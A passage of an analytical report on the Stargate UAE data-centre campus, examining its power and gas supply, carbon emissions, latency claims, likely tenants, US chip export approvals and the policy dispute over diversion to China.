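EWEC invited bids for Taweelah C in July 2024, ten months before the campus announcement, and signed a 21-year contract for its output in June 2026, according to MEES. It was therefore planning the plant for ordinary growth in demand. Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions free water production by 2031* reports that EWEC already expected, before the campus, to need 9.3 gigawatts of additional gas capacity by 2030, some of it from extending the life of old plants. Taweelah C can supply the campus only with power that other customers do not need.

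Industry sources told MEED that Al Nouf, like Al Dhafra, was meant to support the national AI strategy. Those two plants and the round-the-clock solar plant, all in planning before May 2025, add up to 5.3 gigawatts. That is close enough to the size of the campus to suggest a connection, though it may be a coincidence. The campus would draw 6.5 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.3, so the three plants would fall short and leave no reserve for breakdowns. Al Nouf was also still only a plan in 2026, according to Hundt and colleagues.

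### Whether Al Dhafra serves the campus directly

Mordi's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity* reports that Stargate UAE will have four 340-megawatt gas turbines on its own site, citing SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm. The turbines are Ansaldo Energia's AE94.3 model. TAQA ordered four AE94.3A turbines for Al Dhafra, so the Stargate and Al Dhafra plants are almost certainly the same.

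Mordi says desert heat reduces about 1.3 gigawatts to 1 gigawatt of usable output. Hot air is less dense, so a turbine takes in less of it by weight and produces less power. A loss of about a fifth would be normal at 45–50°C. The rest of the difference may be a safety margin in the official figure.

TAQA will sell the Al Dhafra plant's output to EWEC, although the turbines may well stand beside the data centres. In Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra*, the two companies describe the plant as a source of power for "data centre projects" and say TAQA's transmission business will build grid infrastructure to connect new generation to new demand. They do not name the campus. The plant's name doesn't show where it is, because Al Dhafra is the name of both the air base near the campus and the emirate's large western region, where Barakah is.

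Al Dhafra appears to be a grid plant that Abu Dhabi is building mainly because of data centres. Grid power suits the campus better than a private supply would, because other plants could make up the difference if a turbine broke down. A cluster that depended on four turbines alone would lose a quarter of its power if one failed.

The first two buildings were complete in December 2026, five months before Al Dhafra is due. If OpenAI starts using them before then, their electricity must come from existing plants. At a PUE of 1.3, they would draw 260 megawatts, about 1% of Abu Dhabi's installed capacity. The grid has plenty of spare capacity in winter because people use much less air conditioning. The high-voltage connection is more likely to cause a delay than a shortage of generation. EWEC and TAQA do not appear to have announced when that connection will be ready.

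### The war and the gas supply

Abdulaziz Alobaidli, a senior official at Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy, told The National in August 2026 that the war had not interrupted power or water supplies or damaged any of the system's assets. The claim about damage is hard to reconcile with a drone strike at the Barakah nuclear plant on 17 May, unless he meant only the department's own network. The drone hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner security perimeter. One of the four reactors lost outside power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Radiation levels stayed normal.

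Iran's attacks did more damage to the gas supply. Habshan, in Abu Dhabi, is the UAE's main centre for processing gas and distributing it to domestic users. It stopped operating after an attack in March and was supplying the country again by the 24th (bne IntelliNews, *ADNOC restarts Habshan gas plant while LNG export disruptions continue*, 2026). On 3 April, debris from intercepted missiles or drones killed one person and stopped the plant again. Its operator, ADNOC Gas, later said that the plant was running at 60% of capacity and would reach 80% by the end of 2026 and 100% in 2027 (Odisha Bytes, *Attacks In Middle East War Delay UAE's Largest Gas Hub Full Operations*, 2026).

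The power stayed on, perhaps partly because the UAE could export little liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, which left more for its own power plants. Once exports recover, the campus will compete with them for gas. ADNOC Gas has estimated that 5 gigawatts of data-centre demand would take about 1 billion cubic feet of gas a day, according to PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. This implies an efficiency of about 40%, typical of open-cycle plants. Combined-cycle plants would need about three-quarters as much gas. Spreading the data centres across the country, as officials are reportedly considering, would not protect them from a failure at Habshan.

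### Carbon emissions

The governments promised that nuclear, solar and gas would minimise the campus's carbon emissions. Burning 1 billion cubic feet of gas releases about 55,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On ADNOC Gas's estimate, a 5-gigawatt campus running on gas alone would emit about 20 million tonnes a year, or 0.46 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

The next table applies that rate, and lower ones for cleaner supplies, to Stargate UAE's 11.4 terawatt-hours a year. The figure for the average Abu Dhabi mix assumes that 45% of the emirate's electricity is clean, as Alobaidli stated, and that the rest emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. In April 2025, EWEC had claimed that the clean share was more than 55%. All the figures exclude emissions from construction and gas leaks.

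| Supply for Stargate UAE | Tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open-cycle gas only | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| Combined-cycle gas only | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| Average Abu Dhabi mix | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| One round-the-clock solar plant, with open-cycle gas for the rest | 0.11 | 1.2 |

Pairing the solar plant with Al Dhafra makes sense for the first gigawatt, and could cut its emissions by more than three-quarters compared with open-cycle gas. But that estimate credits the campus with all of the solar plant's output. If Abu Dhabi would have built the solar plant anyway to meet its climate targets, then without the campus its electricity would have replaced gas elsewhere, and the campus's real effect on emissions would be closer to the figures in the gas-only rows. The president's statement suggests that AI was part of the reason for building the solar plant, so some of the credit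 may be justified.

The promise looks weak for the whole campus. At a PUE of 1.3, the campus would use 56.9 terawatt-hours a year, and one solar plant would supply less than a sixth of that. If combined-cycle gas supplied the rest, emissions would be about 17 million tonnes a year. Barakah certificates would lower the emissions that G42 or OpenAI reports without changing that total. More solar plants would reduce it, but none appears to have been publicly committed to the campus.

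### Cooling and water

Epoch AI still lists the cooling system at Stargate UAE as unknown, so there is no sound basis for estimating its water use. Evaporative cooling generally uses much more water than dry cooling but less electricity, especially in desert heat. Either method would affect the power supply, because Abu Dhabi relies on desalinated seawater, which takes energy to produce. EWEC is replacing old heat-driven desalination plants with reverse osmosis, which pushes seawater through a membrane. It expects emissions per cubic metre of water to fall from 16 kilograms in 2021 to 1 kilogram by 2031, so if the campus uses evaporative cooling, desalinating its water should emit much less carbon than it would have a few years ago.

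## Which chips and customers will fill the buildings

OpenAI is the only AI company with an announced place on the campus. Its cluster would use 1 of the 5 gigawatts, and the other 4 have no named tenant. Export controls slowed the project in its first year. Since July 2026 they have mattered much less for American companies, but G42's permission to receive chips without a licence expires in April 2027.

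### The promise to serve half the world

The U.S. Department of Commerce promised that American hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres) could use the campus to serve the Global South. It said they could also offer "latency-friendly services" (those with little delay) to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site.

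The population figure is too high. A circle of that radius around Abu Dhabi includes Pakistan, Iran, Turkey, Egypt, Ethiopia and most of India, but not Kolkata, Bangladesh or Nairobi. Adding up the populations inside it gives roughly 2.4 billion people, or 29% of the world. Including all of India and Bangladesh would raise the share to only about a third. Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil are thousands of kilometres outside. According to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said that the campus could reach about four billion people through the UAE's network connections, but The National, which reported the estimate, gave no method for it.

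A signal takes about 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometres through optical fibre and back, though real cables don't run straight, which might add half as much again. A chatbot usually takes a second or more to write an answer, and a model that reasons first can take minutes. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi and 13,000 from the data centres of northern Virginia. Serving a user in Mumbai from Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia would cut the round trip from about 130 milliseconds to 20, and the 110 milliseconds saved is about 2% of a five-second answer.

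A nearby data centre helps with live voice conversation and translation, where people notice pauses of a few tenths of a second, and with games and the remote control of machines. It could also help AI agents that take many steps in sequence. An agent in Abu Dhabi that queried a database in Mumbai 100 times in a row would finish about 11 seconds sooner than one in Virginia. It doesn't help with training a model or processing documents overnight. A data centre in Mumbai would be faster still for Indian users, so the case for Abu Dhabi probably depends more on money, electricity and access to chips than on distance.

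### Who has signed up

G42 (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster it is building "for OpenAI", so OpenAI is the customer, with Oracle as its partner in operating the cluster. The companies do not appear to have published the length of the contract, or how much capacity OpenAI must pay for even if it doesn't need it. OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi have grown since. It has signed agreements there on energy, investment and government use of AI, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If Emirati funds joined that round, they would be helping to finance the campus's main customer.

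The next group is much less certain. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in "advanced talks" with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus. None of the five appears to have announced a lease there since. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm design chips, so they may have been discussing sales to G42 rather than renting space. Fast Company Middle East lists all three, along with Microsoft, as partners whose work with G42 would benefit from the chips Washington approved in November 2025. Google and Elon Musk's xAI have permission to bring chips into the UAE, but neither has publicly committed to the campus.

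Emirati users are likely to be customers, though probably through OpenAI and Oracle rather than as tenants with their own buildings. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the full gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, The Straits Times reported. The government wants AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations by about April 2028. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 59.4% of the UAE's population already used generative AI, the highest share of any country.

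The UAE has only about 11 million people. A gigawatt can power about 500,000 current Nvidia chips, or one for every 22 residents, and one chip can serve many users at once. Domestic demand could fill part of the first gigawatt but seems unlikely to fill all five, even though AI agents will use far more computing than chatbots do. Most of the campus would have to train models or serve people abroad.

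Foreign customers are the least documented group. Xiao wants AI services to become an Emirati export, but G42's project announcement doesn't name any overseas customers or forecast export revenue. The South China Morning Post describes a national strategy of exporting language models to markets that products such as ChatGPT serve poorly. That strategy is an awkward fit for a campus whose only named AI tenant is the maker of ChatGPT, although G42 could sell its own models from other buildings.

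### Microsoft's 200 megawatts

Microsoft is the best candidate for a second tenant, because it announced a 200-megawatt expansion with Khazna soon after the reported talks. The expansion is due to start before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. Its size and timing match those of the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, so the two projects are easy to confuse.

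Microsoft's 200MW expansion is almost certainly separate from the campus. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce 200MW UAE data centre expansion* mentions Stargate UAE as another of Khazna's projects, and Microsoft's long account of its Emirati investments doesn't mention the campus. Satellite images from November 2025 also suggest the projects are separate, because they showed only OpenAI's two buildings, and a third would have come too late for Microsoft's date. Khazna's data centre in Ajman could house part of Microsoft's expansion, but neither company has confirmed a site.

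Microsoft is also unlikely to take a large share of the campus on its current budget. It plans $5.5 billion of capital spending in the UAE from 2026 to 2029. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 million per megawatt, that would buy about 145 megawatts of buildings and chips, or somewhat more if Khazna pays for the buildings. The expansion already announced would use most or all of that capacity.

Even if Microsoft's expansion is on the campus, it would fill only 5% of the remaining 4 gigawatts. In October 2025, Khazna aimed to add only a little over 1 gigawatt in five years, in the UAE and abroad, which is hardly more than Stargate UAE alone.

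### The export approvals

In September 2025, Microsoft became the first company to get licences from the Trump administration to ship chips to the UAE. The licences cover the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, in addition to the 21,500 A100-equivalents Microsoft already had there. The new chips are GB300s, each of which does roughly seven or eight times as much arithmetic as an A100, so the licences probably cover about 8,000 GB300s, which would use about 16 megawatts.

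G42 had to wait longer than American companies did. In July 2025 American officials were discussing whether to cut off its direct access to chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the first Nvidia licences under the new partnership covered only American companies with data centres in the UAE.

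The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on strict security and reporting conditions. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the first two buildings' capacity. A GB300 module carries two graphics processors, so if Commerce was counting modules, the approved chips would use 140 megawatts. Either way, the approval was too small to fill both buildings, and the remaining chips had to come through other companies' licences or wait for new rules.

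On 8 May 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not give a quantity, recipient or site. Microsoft was already using Nvidia chips in the country, so he presumably meant the first batch under the 2025 partnership. The two buildings were seven months from completion, so any chips meant for them would have to be stored or used elsewhere until then.

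### What country group A:5 changes

The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE into group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment, but made an exception for AI chips. Without that exception, the move would have opened chip sales to any ordinary Emirati buyer, because Commerce does not currently enforce the chip licence requirement for A:5 countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that press reports overstated the rule when they said it made advanced computing hardware licence-free for the UAE.

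The official text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists who can now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no expiry date

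Everyone else still needs a licence or has to apply to join the list, and Commerce promises a decision within 30 days. Khazna is not on the list, so G42 or Core42 would presumably have to receive any chips that OpenAI and Oracle do not import themselves. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm are not on it either, but they can still sell to companies that are. The rule does not limit the number of chips, and it does not include the reported figure of 500,000 a year or G42's share.

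In practice, OpenAI and Oracle no longer need permission for each large order. Their pace now depends on Nvidia's production, their own money and how quickly Khazna finishes buildings. But G42 must become a US company or apply again to keep its approval after 6 April. Bloomberg reported that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option is to set up a new company in the US, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment on the talks.

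This makes it more important to settle who will own the chips at Stargate UAE. If OpenAI or Oracle imports them, the cluster can keep growing after April whatever happens to G42. If G42 imports them, the first 200 megawatts could be full before the April deadline, but the other 800 would depend on a new approval. Commerce would probably grant it, given what it has already approved, but lenders may not want to finance a data centre on that assumption.

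### How long the chips would take to arrive

Before the July rule, the draft annual quota that Malay Mail reported was the best guide to how quickly chips could fill the campus. The table shows how many years that would take for each share of the quota, assuming 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

| Supply | 200 megawatts (100,000 chips) | 1 gigawatt (500,000 chips) | 5 gigawatts (2.5 million chips) |
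|---|---|---|---|
| G42's share, 100,000 a year | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| American companies' share, 400,000 a year | 3 months | 15 months | 6 years and 3 months |
| Whole quota, 500,000 a year | 10 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |

The five-year estimate for the first gigawatt assumes that G42 is the only supplier of its chips, buys its full quota every year and sends every chip there, and that the campus's capacity is IT power. The 2 kilowatts per chip include its share of the surrounding processors, networking and storage. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) separately put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects the finished gigawatt to hold the equivalent of about 2 million, so G42's share would fill only half to three-quarters of it.

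Newer chips could shorten the wait or lengthen it, depending on how officials count them. Suppose a future chip needs 4 kilowatts and does three times as much computing as a GB300. A gigawatt would then power 250,000 of them. If each counted as one chip against a quota of 100,000 a year, filling the gigawatt would take two and a half years. But Commerce's November approval was for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s. Counted that way, the 250,000 chips would equal 750,000 GB300s and take seven and a half years.

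Under the A:5 rule, five years is probably far too pessimistic. OpenAI and Oracle can import chips without a published limit, as can G42 until April. The two governments may still have a private understanding about quantities, since neither has published the quota or withdrawn it. For the first gigawatt, though, construction now looks like a tighter limit than export permission.

### The dispute over putting this much computing in the UAE

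Critics worry most that China will get the chips or access to them, mainly because of G42's past. A 2022 US intelligence assessment found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report described in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee objected to the number of chips, because lifting the Biden-era caps would let the UAE receive three or four times as many and build some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

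Democrats have also questioned the motives for the approvals. Before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. At a hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion that the purchase had secured the UAE access to chips, saying the US wants to export them anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct.

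Supporters see a chance to tie the Gulf to American technology. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) argues that Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips to export many, so American companies can win the region before it does. It also points to the Gulf's capital and electricity, which American AI companies need. Amos Hochstein, an energy envoy under Biden, argued at a Semafor event that the US has never managed to restrict technology for long and should court allies that might otherwise turn to China.

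The supporters have the better case on smuggling. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the server racks. Nvidia puts 72 GB300 processors in a rack, so 100,000 of them would fill about 1,400 racks, which a small team could check in a day or two. Patel and colleagues think large-scale diversion is unlikely, partly because American companies would operate most of the chips. But they warn against relying on software that reports a chip's location, since someone with physical access could fake the signal.

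However, counting racks doesn't reveal who is using them. A Chinese company could rent computing through a subsidiary or shell company without moving any chips. Patel and colleagues give the example of Sophgo, through which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended up making most of the processors for Huawei's AI chips. They also point out that an advanced model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, take up only a few terabytes. A spy who copied them would get the product of billions of dollars of work without removing any racks.

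G42's answer to the rental problem is its Regulated Technology Environment, along with a newer monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy says the new system tracks every workload cryptographically and lets American partners check in real time who is using the chips. That would address the problem much better than inspections, but the system is a voluntary pilot. After the two governments met in March 2026, the State Department said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Its value will depend on whether American officials can verify the data themselves, because G42 would run both the cluster and much of the monitoring.

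Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the A:5 decision "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). His argument has some merit because G42's approval expires and Commerce can ask for more safeguards before renewing it. American majority ownership would give Washington more legal control over the company, but not over the land, the power supply or the buildings.

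The UAE would also gain influence over the US as the campus grew. If OpenAI depended on it for several gigawatts, Abu Dhabi could threaten to restrict access or electricity during a dispute over something else, such as arms sales or relations with China. The UAE would be taking a risk too, because it would need American chips, spare parts and software updates to keep the buildings useful. OpenAI could probably move its work elsewhere easily at 200 megawatts, but replacing 5 gigawatts could take years, so Washington has good reason to settle the terms on access before the later phases go ahead.
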